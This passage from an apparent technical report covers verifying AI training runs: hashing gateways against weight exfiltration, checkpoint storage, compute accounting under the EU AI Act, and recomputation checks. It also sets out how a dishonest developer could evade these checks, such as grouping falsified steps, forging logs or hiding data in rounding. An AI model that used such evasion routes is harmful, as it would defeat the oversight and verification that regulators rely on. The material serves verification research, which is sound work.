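4. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between packets cannot carry a message.
5. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the *payload*, the packet's actual content, together with those of neighbouring packets.
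6. The hash goes to the verifier over a separate fibre. A device under the prover's control evens out its timing, and a splitter gives the prover a copy, so the prover can confirm that only hashes leave.
7. The packet continues to the encryption equipment and the outside world.

The prover stores the plain data and the verifier stores only hashes. If the verifier challenges a hash, the prover sends the corresponding data to a secure facility for examination. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens from its hash within a month, which is one reason to hash many packets together.

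This design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, because each side can watch the other's equipment through optical splitters. That makes it attractive for rival states, but nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They estimate that twelve hashing circuits could together process 410 gigabits per second and fit on about 13% of a programmable chip costing around $4,000. Others have built devices that clean up headers at 100 gigabits per second, so the target speed looks realistic, but the complete design still needs to be tested in hardware.

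Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for data centres that answer customers' requests. The answers can hide information, because slight rounding differences give the prover some choice over the wording. They estimate that in the worst case 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A cluster that only trains models sends no answers, so it does not have this weakness. If the run is deterministic, the verifier can also recompute the outgoing checkpoints exactly.

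The gateway cannot record gradients or anything else that stays inside the building, so it can only complement taps between the servers. It also has to be the only way for data to leave the building, which requires physically monitoring it. Evidence from within the chips, such as the weight snapshots that firmware takes in Shavit's scheme, could supplement both the gateway and the taps.

### How much to keep

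The hashes take up little space, but the verifier eventually needs some of the data they were computed from. One copy of Llama's weights is 810 gigabytes, so saving the weights at 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. Repeating a full step also requires the optimiser state. If its two extra numbers per weight use four bytes each, they add 3.24 terabytes, for a total of about 4 terabytes per step.

| What the prover keeps | Weights only | With optimiser state | What the verifier can check |
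|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 932 petabytes | 4,660 petabytes | Any step, immediately |
| The last 100 steps | 81 terabytes | 405 terabytes | Only the last nine minutes or so |
| Every 1,000th step | 0.9 petabytes | 4.7 petabytes | Any step, after repeating up to 999 others (needs the optimiser state) |

Keeping every step may be feasible, but it would be expensive. Cankaya and colleagues put the price of a 28-terabyte hard drive at about €500. At that price, drives for all the weights would cost about €17 million, and adding the optimiser state would bring the total to €83 million. Peigné and colleagues work with a budget of $100 million for the whole run, so storing both could cost almost as much as training. The prover would also have to write about 150 gigabytes per second continuously for 70 days for the weights alone.

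Peigné and colleagues propose a rolling window, in which each new copy of the weights replaces the oldest. This takes little storage and works well for surprise checks during the run, but the verifier must challenge within minutes. A window of a full day would need about 13 petabytes for the weights. Even then, an auditor who becomes suspicious in the third month could not examine the first month of the run.

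With sparse checkpoints, the prover can reconstruct any step by loading the checkpoint before it and repeating the training from there. If it saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it has to repeat about 500 steps on average. That takes about 44 minutes on all the original chips, or about three days on 1% of them if the software can reproduce the original order of additions on fewer chips. Training must also be deterministic, or the repeated steps will not match the recorded hashes.

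Saving every 100th step cuts the repetition by a factor of ten. It needs 47 petabytes, or about €830,000 worth of drives, not counting the cost of servers, electricity and spare copies. For a $100 million run, this looks like a good compromise, perhaps with a short rolling window for surprise checks. Peigné and colleagues propose that the prover also commit to the checkpoint interval. Otherwise, the prover could delete the checkpoints around a falsified stretch of the run and claim it never planned to save them.

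## Measuring how much compute was used

Records and checkpoints show what the chips calculated in a given step, but the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the total compute used to train a model. Chips have no trustworthy meter for that total. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no sealed usage log, and whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. A verifier therefore has to estimate the total, either from the model and its data or from the chips and their running time.

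### Counting from the model

The first estimate applies to *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token:

```
C ≈ 6 × P × D
```

Training compute is approximately C = 6PD, where C is the number of FLOP, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. In the *forward pass*, in which the model makes its prediction, the chips multiply each weight by an incoming number and add the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight and token. In the backward pass, they calculate how the error depends on each layer's weights and on its inputs. The previous layer needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per weight and token. The optimiser adds very little because it updates each weight only once per step, while the two passes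 take nearly 100 million operations per weight in a step with 16 million tokens.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79×10^25 FLOP. This matches Meta's published figure of 3.8×10^25, but Meta probably used the same formula, so the match is weak evidence. The same is true of older models such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15×10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14×10^23.

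The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, because this arithmetic involves no weights. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of how fast chips can run language models, counts it separately for Llama 3. If each token is compared only with earlier ones, this arithmetic adds to the formula's total a share roughly equal to the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the layer width. At Meta's usual 8,192 tokens, it adds 8,192 / (12 × 16,384), or about 4%. At 128,000 tokens, the longest text the model supports according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), it adds about two thirds. A verifier can ignore this part of attention for most of Meta's run, but not for the stages with very long texts.

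For sparse models, P should be the number of *active* weights, meaning those used to process each token. In the usual design, a *mixture of experts*, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic for that token. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights but uses only 40 billion per token. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.7×10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, but using the total number of weights would give 3.7×10^25, well above it.

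The size of a checkpoint doesn't show how many experts the router picks, so the verifier has to get this number from the specification and confirm it by repeating a training step. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that complex architectures make compute harder to estimate and that standard methods are needed.

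### Counting from the chips

The second estimate multiplies the number of chips (N), their running time in seconds (L), their peak rate (H) and their average utilisation (U):

```
C = N × L × H × U
```

*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later updates, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. The European Commission (2025) uses a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the H100 in its guidance on estimating compute. This rate is for 16-bit arithmetic, which Meta used, and the 8-bit peak is about twice as high. At the 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 1.10×10^26 FLOP in the listed time.

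No run reaches the peak rate, because chips spend part of each step waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The two estimates agree only if Meta's chips averaged 34.5% of their peak rate (3.79×10^25 divided by 1.10×10^26). But *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI infrastructure, records that Meta reported a utilisation of 38 to 43%. At that utilisation, the hardware formula gives 4.2 to 4.7×10^25 FLOP, which is 10 to 25% more than the model formula gives.

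Some of this gap may come from how people count the operations used for attention. Meta's first LLaMA model with 65 billion weights processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100 chip. At six operations per weight per token, that is 148 trillion FLOP per second, or 47.5% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.46% for the same run. The higher figure may include comparisons between all pairs of tokens, even those with later tokens, which the model ignores. That would explain the difference. The same convention would raise the implied utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B from 34.5% to 37.4%, close to the bottom of Meta's range.

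Lost time probably explains much of the rest. Reported utilisation normally covers only the time when chips are training, but chip-hours also accumulate during restarts. Losing about 8% of the time would lower utilisation from 40.5%, the middle of Meta's range, to 37.4%. Meta's run stopped between eight and nine times a day, so this would mean losing about 13 minutes per stop, which is plausible. The listed chip-hours may also include abandoned steps, tests or post-training, none of which are counted in the 15.6 trillion tokens.

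Even a tenth of Meta's run is a lot of compute, so a verifier shouldn't accept an explanation for lost hours just because it is plausible. The prover's log of interruptions should account for each lost hour.

The two estimates can also agree when both are wrong. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the model formula, by multiplying the tokens per second by the operations per token and dividing by the peak rate. If the prover understates the number of weights, the calculated utilisation also falls, and both formulas give the same false total. The verifier must then judge whether the utilisation is believable. If Meta had claimed half as many weights, its chips would appear to have run at about 17% of their peak, which would be strange for such an experienced team. A small understatement would not stand out. The verifier can catch more understatements by timing some steps on the prover's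 machines and calculating the arithmetic per step from the specification.

Utilisation can also be measured in two ways. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results after the forward pass and calculate them again in the backward pass. This repeats up to a whole forward pass, raising the 6 in the formula to as much as 8. *Hardware utilisation* includes the repeated arithmetic, while *model utilisation* leaves it out. *MLSYSIM* reports 57.8% hardware utilisation and 46.2% model utilisation for PaLM, a Google language model trained on 6,144 of the company's own chips, so mistaking the first figure for the second would cause a 25% error.

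### Electricity as a third check

Electricity use is a rougher measure, but an electricity company or the verifier can meter it without relying on the prover's computers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a rated power of 700 watts per chip. Chips drawing that much constantly would have used about 21.6 gigawatt-hours over 30.84 million chip-hours.

A building's electricity meter covers other processors, network equipment and cooling as well as the AI chips, and the chips don't always draw their rated power. If the meter shows 32 gigawatt-hours for the period of the run, and the verifier knows only that each chip, with its share of everything else, uses between 0.8 and 1.2 kilowatts, then the chips worked for a total of between 27 and 40 million hours. To convert chip-hours to FLOP, the verifier also needs the utilisation, which is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved,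 because a badly organised run can use almost as much electricity as an efficient one.

| Estimate | Inputs | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 405 billion weights; 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8×10^25 |
| Chips | 30.84 million chip-hours; 38 to 43% utilisation | 4.2 to 4.7×10^25 |
| Electricity | 32 gigawatt-hours (illustrative); 0.8 to 1.2 kilowatts per chip; 38 to 43% utilisation | 3.6 to 6.1×10^25 |

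The electricity estimate would expose a prover that reported only a third of its chip-hours, but not one that left out a tenth. All three estimates cover only the chips and the meter that the verifier knows about.

### What the European Commission tells providers to count

The law needs both a definition of training compute and a way to measure it. The current definition is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the Commission's website dates 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, gives two different dates in 2026 but describes the same 10^23 FLOP threshold. That threshold is one of the criteria for whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

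For models below the level of systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, providers must estimate the *cumulative* compute, which as a general rule includes everything that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change so quickly, but it gives these examples:

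| Activity | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that are not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
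| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Training a parent model for *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the parent's outputs | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Providers may use either formula or any other method, but they must document their assumptions. They count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer cannot reduce the total by switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. The Commission's worked examples show that compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. A language model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens uses 7.5×10^22 FLOP, which is below the lower threshold. Another with only 600 million weights exceeds that threshold, at 1.3×10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion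 tokens.

One of the Commission's footnotes seems to contain a mistake. The Commission says that 6 × P × D works for a dense model if its *number of weights* is much larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. By that test, the formula would work for a model with a billion weights on texts of hundreds of millions of tokens, even though attention would then take up nearly all the arithmetic. The Llama calculation above shows that the relevant quantity is the layer width, which is probably what the Commission meant.

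The estimate must be within 30% of the reported figure, in the provider's best judgement. If a provider reports Meta's figure of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the true total may lie between about 2.7 and 4.9×10^25. That whole range is above the 10^25 threshold, so the error makes no legal difference. But a provider that reports 8×10^24 could have used 1.04×10^25, just over the threshold. The margin seems reasonable for an estimate that providers may have to make before training ends. It is much too wide for a verifier who wants to account for all the chips, because 30% of Meta's total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, enough to put a model over the threshold.

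### Disputed items

Failed runs are hard to classify. The Commission excludes exploratory research and discarded experiments in synthetic data, because they improve the model only through the lessons people learn. It does not say whether to count the abandoned steps when a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint after a jump in the error. Those steps updated the weights, but the updated weights no longer exist. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all of a project's compute upstream of the final system, which seems to include the abandoned steps.

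Counting compute spent on failures would penalise a developer for bad luck or for research that led nowhere, but leaving it out gives a developer a reason to call useful work a failure. A prover can log every job, whatever its purpose, and apply the legal definition afterwards. The verifier needs the full log anyway to determine how the chip-hours were used.

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per weight, compared with six for training on it. But in post-training, Meta typically kept one of every 10 to 30 answers. If the answers are equally long and the same model generates them and is trained on them, generation takes 20 to 60 operations per weight for each token kept, or about three to ten times as much as one round of training on that token. Counting only training tokens would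 leave out the compute used for generation, which is why the Commission includes discarded samples.

The exception for public data is harder to defend on technical grounds, because publishing a data set doesn't change how much compute went into it. The Commission justifies it on practical grounds, since developers may be unable to tell synthetic text on the web from other text. Distillation creates a larger gap. If a developer distils a small model from Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the 3.8×10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model don't count towards the small one, however much it learned from its parent.

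The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers throughout the run. The Commission's table of exclusions covers *training* a reward model, but the guidance does not mention using it to score answers. Generating and scoring answers probably both count under the general rule, since they contribute to the model's capabilities.

Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware formula less reliable. When a model generates text one token at a time, chips often spend most of their time fetching weights from memory. Suppose a run spends half its chip-hours on training at 40% utilisation and half on generation at 10%. Average utilisation is 25%, so a verifier who applied the 40% figure to the whole run would overestimate the compute by 60%. The prover should therefore log the two activities separately.

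The compute count for a fine-tuned model includes the compute used to train the model it started from. If a developer spends 6×10^23 FLOP on fine-tuning a base model that took 9.5×10^24, the total is 1.01×10^25, and the new model crosses the threshold although the base model did not. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if the modification passes a separate compute threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the company's documentation duties then cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too.

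Developers often make many variants of one base model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* suggests that regulators could apply rules to a developer or a family of models, because separate requirements for near-identical models may be redundant.

### Accounting for everything a company computes

Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme from November 2026 covers a company's whole computing budget, including research and customer requests. It measures chip-hours, which avoids having to estimate utilisation but doesn't show how much arithmetic the chips did in an hour.

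In the first stage, the company logs every workload as one of four types: research and development, running models for customers, running them internally, or monitoring. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the chip type, the time window and the person or account responsible. For research, the company also logs the code and data. For customer requests, it logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used in training, and it keeps transcripts unless the customer has an agreement that forbids storing them. If an AI agent starts a research job, the log links the job to the agent so that an auditor can trace a chain of work that no human started directly.

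The company then converts the hours into a common unit such as *H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses this unit to estimate the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100 by peak 16-bit rate, but about 0.6 by memory speed, which often matters more for generating text. A company could make its research look smaller by choosing the ratio that suits it, so Dean and Larsen want it to publish the ratios.

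Chip-hours can't be converted into an amount of arithmetic if the log doesn't record which chips were used. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page reports 810,100 chip-hours on a research cluster for the year to date. The cluster's accounting software records that a job used a graphics chip but not which model, so the university can only estimate what the hours were worth. For a job that could have run on either A100s or H100s, the peak arithmetic would be uncertain by a factor of three.

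Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which workloads count as "capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. The company separately estimates idle time, such as spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that have not started work. Their illustrative company divides its compute as follows:

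| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Customer requests that feed into training | 2% |
| Other customer requests | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |

The first two rows make up the 66% that the company devotes to capabilities. To slow down, it would move most of this to other uses.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the shares every two weeks, along with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen in proportion to their compute. If the company had misclassified a tenth of that compute, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time, although readers would still have to recognise it from its description. Dean and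 Larsen recommend publishing the figures first in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and later in financial reports or another channel where false statements carry penalties. They expect such penalties to make directors check the figures more carefully.

A third-party auditor then verifies the disclosure. Lifland divides this job into confirming that the compute the auditor can see was allocated as claimed, and making sure the auditor can see all of it. Rented chips complicate both tasks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the computing power that developers use from what they own, because some developers rent most of their computing power from other companies. Epoch's outside estimates of use could give an auditor a rough total to compare with the one the company reports.

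The scheme's main weaknesses are that the company produces the logs and that people can disagree about what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. They base this estimate on their own analysis of possible evasions and countermeasures, and they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

How much the 6% error matters also depends on what it is a percentage of. Dean and Larsen consider capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of the reported share, a company that reports 15% could really be using about 16%. If it is 6% of the company's total compute, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

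## Checking a run by recomputing parts of it

A compute estimate is only as accurate as the prover's account of which training steps it ran. The most direct way to check that account is to repeat the training, but repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original run, so verifiers repeat a random sample.

### Drawing and repeating segments

The prover divides the run into *segments*, stretches of consecutive steps with a checkpoint at each end. A check then works like this:

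1. The prover puts all the checkpoints and the list of batches into a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the root.
2. The verifier draws segments at random, using numbers that nobody could have known before step 1. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, suggest the hash of the next block on a public ledger.
3. For each chosen segment, the prover hands over the opening checkpoint, the batches and the closing checkpoint. The verifier confirms that they belong to the tree.
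4. The verifier loads the opening checkpoint and repeats the steps.
5. It compares its result with the closing checkpoint, either bit by bit or within a tolerance.

The closing checkpoint of one segment should also be the opening checkpoint of the next. *OVIG* ensures this by having the prover commit to a single ordered sequence of checkpoints. The first must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model that the prover delivers. Nguyen and colleagues' protocol does not yet require this, and they point out that a trainer could show segments from one run and deliver the model from another. Closing this gap takes little compute, because the verifier only has to compare hashes.

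### How many segments to check

Suppose the prover has falsified a share q of the segments. Each random draw picks an honest segment with probability 1 − q, so k draws all miss the false ones with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

```
P = 1 − (1 − q)^k          and so          k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)
```

If q is 1% and the verifier wants a 99% chance of detection, k is ln(0.01) / ln(0.99), or about 460 checks. In a run of 10,000 segments, that means repeating about 4.6% of the training.

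Each of the 10,000 segments in Meta's run would contain about 115 steps, and the checkpoints would fill roughly 40 petabytes. Repeating 460 segments, or 4.6% of the run, would take about 1.4 million chip-hours, which is two months on 1,000 H100s. Shavit expects provers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, so 4.6% is probably tolerable.

If the prover falsified only one segment, the same sample has a 4.6% chance of including it.

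| False segments out of 10,000 | Checks needed for a 99% chance of detection | Share of the training repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 | 0.4% |
| 100 | about 460 | 4.6% |
| 10 | about 3,700 | 37% |
| 1 | 9,900 | 99% |

The last two rows are calculated for a verifier that never draws the same segment twice. The formula allows for repeats, so it would give about 4,600 checks for ten false segments.

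Shorter segments help only against fraud that is spread out. If the prover alters 100 steps at random points in the run, most of them fall in different short segments, and the verifier has many chances to find one. If the prover alters 100 steps in a row, they may all fit into one segment. A prover that understands this will group its changes, because the chance of finding them is then roughly the share of the run that the verifier repeats, however finely it divides the rest of the run.

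### Frauds that change many steps and frauds that change few

A prover has to falsify a large part of a run to save much computing. Saving a quarter of the computing, for example, means skipping about a quarter of the steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for a cloud company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B for a client. By its calculation, checking 5% of the work has an 87% chance of catching a company that skipped a quarter of the steps, and a 99% chance of catching one that skipped half. Training a smaller model than declared, or using a forbidden method throughout, would affect nearly every segment.

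An attacker can change what a model does in a few chosen cases by altering a small share of its training steps. In an experiment described in *OVIG*, an attacker picked ten of an image classifier's predictions to change and altered 100 of the 10,000 training steps for each. All ten predictions changed as intended. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

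Editing the weights directly takes even fewer steps. Jin and colleagues consider a company that changes a tenth of the weights at a single step. The client must check half of the work to have a 50% chance of catching the change.

A prover may also need to falsify only one segment to exceed a compute limit. Suppose it declares 115 steps between two checkpoints but trains for 100,000. If it reports every other segment accurately, a sample of 460 segments will probably miss the false one. However, the weights will have moved unusually far between those two checkpoints. At the earlier estimate of five seconds per step, the segment will also have lasted almost six days instead of about ten minutes, unless the prover did the extra work on other chips.

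A verifier should add specific segments to the ones it draws at random for recomputation. It can choose the segments in which the weights moved furthest, those around each restart, and the first and last segments of the run. The random draws are still necessary because a prover that knows these rules will hide its changes in other segments.

### From Proof-of-Learning to training transcripts

Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021 as *Proof-of-Learning*, to help developers prove that they had trained a model that someone else claimed to own. As Shavit describes the method, the developer keeps a training transcript. The verifier confirms that the starting weights look random, then repeats some segments of the training. It accepts a segment if the distance between the weights it reaches at the end and those in the transcript is below a limit. According to *Verde* (Arun, St.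 Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the verifier chooses the segments with the largest weight changes, on the assumption that honest training usually changes the weights only slightly at a time.

Researchers later found that early schemes could accept records that honest training had not produced.

Shavit's *Proof-of-Training-Transcript* (2023) addresses a harder problem than ownership disputes, where a forger has only the finished weights and the unsorted data. A developer that breaks a training rule also has the genuine training record, which it can use to construct a false one. To hide a forbidden run, it may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training.

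Shavit therefore sets three requirements for a protocol. It must accept genuine transcripts with high probability, and it must finish the check within a fixed time. It must also prevent anyone with less than a certain amount of computing power from producing a transcript with substantially different data or settings that reliably passes the check for the same final weights. The larger that amount, the stronger the protocol. Shavit leaves designing a protocol that provably meets these requirements to future work.

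He does identify some advantages for the verifier. The prover must commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will apply, so the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Requiring a seed for the starting weights also stops a prover from reporting one long run as many short ones, each below a compute limit.

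### Testing whether the model saw the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check that takes less computation in 2023. Models tend to *overfit* to data they have just trained on, so they predict it better than similar data they have not seen. A verifier can load a checkpoint and measure the model's error on the batches the prover says it used just before that checkpoint. If the model does no better on them than on unused data of the same kind, the prover's claim is doubtful.

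The test needs only forward passes, which take about a third of the arithmetic of training on the same data. It can help expose a prover that invents a list of training data, but it reveals little about what else happened in a training step. The *OVIG* experiments included a simplified version of the test. An attacker who altered the gradients passed it easily, because the model really had trained on the declared data and showed the expected memorization. The attack changed 86% of the chosen predictions, the same success rate as with no check.

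### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Later designs usually combine a commitment to the whole run with random selection of the parts to recompute, but they still need a reliable way to compare results when the two sides use different chips. Proof-of-Learning summarises the difference between two sets of weights in a single number, so millions of small rounding differences can hide a significant change to a few weights.

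*OVIG* compares gradients instead. After repeating a segment, the verifier calculates the gradient twice on the same batch, once with its own weights from the end of the segment and once with the prover's. It sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and compares them with limits at many points, from the smallest 1% up to the largest. An unusual change to a few values then shows up among the largest differences, even if the average difference is small.

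The limits are three times the largest differences observed between honest repetitions on ten types of chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The tests covered two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Simulated cheaters left out a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, calculated with less precision or slightly altered the inputs. The verifier rejected every altered segment it examined.

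A more serious test used an attacker who knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen predictions as hard as those limits allowed. The attack on Qwen3-4B never succeeded against the gradient check, even with segments of 2,000 steps. When the check measured the distance between weights instead, the attack always failed with one-step segments, succeeded 31% of the time with 400 steps, and always succeeded with 2,000. Longer segments need a looser limit on distance, which lets the attacker move the weights further.

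Fewer than 0.5% of honest repetitions broke the limits when the configuration stayed the same. The highest rate was 1.1%, when the limits came from one data set and the training used another. At that rate, an honest prover would fail at least one of 25 independent checks about 24% of the time, so the verifier should recalibrate the limits when the data change substantially.

The estimate of computing and storage assumes a million training steps, divided into 500 segments. Five verifiers each repeat the same 25 segments, or 5% of the run, and the whole system adds 14.3% to the computing needed for training. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. These figures are for fine-tuning 25 million weights of Qwen3-4B, and the checkpoints of a frontier run would be far larger.

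The perfect detection rate applies only to segments that the verifiers open. A provider that alters one segment out of 500 still has a 95% chance of escaping a 5% sample. *OVIG* addresses this by requiring a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails a check. In the cost estimate, the deposit must be at least $493 if the verifiers open 5% of the segments, and $2,436 if they open only 1%. Such a deposit may deter a cloud company that wants to save money on a routine job, but it would hardly deter a state.

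### Forged runs and the limits of statistics

Checking a run from its statistics alone, without repeating any training, would take much less computation. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The models separated particle-physics signals from background noise, told cats from dogs, or reconstructed handwritten digits. For every step, the trainer reported 15 or 16 statistics about the gradients and weights, such as their overall size.

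These statistics can reveal crude tampering. One of them measures how consistently the entries of a gradient point in the same direction. If an attacker reverses the sign of a random share s of the entries, this measure falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its original value. Reversing 10% of the entries reduces it to about 64%, and reversing 30% reduces it to about 16%.

A forged run is much harder to recognise. In the experiment, the forger stopped training early and filled in the rest of the log by copying genuine statistics and adding a little noise. Three anomaly detectors were barely better than chance at telling forged runs from honest ones.

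Repeating segments of the run caught the forgers. For each skipped step, the forger committed its last real checkpoint again, so the recorded weights stopped changing. The verifier repeated ten segments of 50 steps each and measured how far its weights were from the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights should have moved.

| Share of the run that was forged | Forged runs that should pass, at most | Forged runs that passed the full check |
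|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31 to 47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2 to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The results are close to the formula, although each figure comes from only 45 runs. Most of the excess over the formula was due to chance in which segments were drawn. But in one forged run, the verifier picked a partly false segment, in which the forger had really trained for 35 of the 50 steps, and the run still passed because the tolerance was too wide. For the cat-and-dog model, whose calculations did not repeat exactly, the worst-case tolerance was 84% of the distance that the weights should have moved. That is far too loose to catch subtle changes, so sampling works much better with deterministic software.

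Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. However, the complete method takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, because the verifier also trains its own model to learn what statistics from an honest run look like. Nobody would do that for a frontier model. Only the segment sampling is likely to be useful at that scale, and it accounted for nearly all of the detection.

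### When the verifier should reveal its choices

To save storage, Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer commit to the checkpoints of one *epoch* (one pass through the data) at a time. The verifier then reveals which segments it wants from that epoch, and the trainer deletes the others. This reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, if the trainer knows that the verifier will check ten segments in total, it can fake the rest of the run without risk of being caught once the tenth has been chosen.

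Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training has finished before revealing anything. They warn that checks during training may also reveal how often the verifier looks and which parts it prefers. But with this approach, the prover must keep every checkpoint, and the verifier can't stop a forbidden run early.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a better compromise, which they have not yet implemented. The verifier decides separately for each segment whether to check it, with the same small probability every time. The prover then can't predict the total number of checks or use earlier choices to predict later ones. With a probability of 4.6% per segment, the verifier would still repeat about 460 of Meta's 10,000 segments on average, and the prover could delete the others as the run went on.

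### Checking a few layers at a time

Jin and colleagues consider clients who pay a company to fine-tune a secret model and never see its weights. The company would repeat the work in a trusted execution environment on its own servers. Repeating a segment normally requires enough memory for the whole model, and such an environment is usually too small for a large model and its optimiser state, so they divide the model as well as the run.

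The method divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. During training, the company records the numbers that pass between neighbouring groups of layers in the forward and backward passes. It also records each group's weights and optimiser state at the start and end of each block. With these records, the trusted environment can repeat one block without loading the rest of the model. It then checks that the block's inputs and outputs fit the neighbouring blocks.

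The client can choose which blocks to check based on the kind of fraud it fears. For example, poisoned data enter the model through the first group of layers, so a client worried about poisoning can check blocks there. Jin and colleagues consider an attack from another study that used 1,401 poisoned examples. With blocks of four steps, these examples would affect at least 22 blocks in the first group. Checking 10% of the blocks in that group would reveal the attack about 90% of the time. Checking 10% of all blocks would give roughly the same chance but take several times as much work.

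Recording the extra data slowed training by 11 to 28% for Qwen3-14B and by 18 to 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger blocks slowed training less. The records for 2,048 training examples took up 131 to 304 gigabytes, depending on the model and the size of the blocks.

The checks are slow. With the largest blocks, repeating one block of Qwen3-14B in the trusted environment took 122 seconds, while the whole fine-tuning job took 115 seconds on AI chips without recording. The company can check many blocks at once on ordinary processors, so the delay may be acceptable for a small job, but it would be a serious obstacle for pre-training. The detection rates were calculated from the number of affected blocks rather than measured against real attackers.

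### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If the verifier recomputes a segment and gets a different result, the prover may claim that the verifier made the mistake. A third party, the *referee*, can settle the dispute without recomputing the segment. The two sides agree on the checkpoint at the start of the segment and disagree on the one at the end, so there must be a first point at which their calculations differ.

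The referee can find this point by *bisection*. It asks both sides for the hash of the checkpoint halfway through. If the hashes match, the first disagreement lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. The referee repeats this within that half until one step is left. It can then search the operations within that step in the same way.

Each round halves the range, so even a very long calculation needs few rounds. Meta's run had about 1.15 million steps, so 21 rounds are enough to find the disputed step (2^21 is about 2.1 million). If a step consists of 10,000 operations, such as matrix multiplications, another 14 rounds find the operation (2^14 = 16,384). In total, the referee needs 35 rounds to pick one operation out of 11.5 billion. A dispute about a single segment of 115 steps needs only 7 rounds to find the step and 14 to find the operation.

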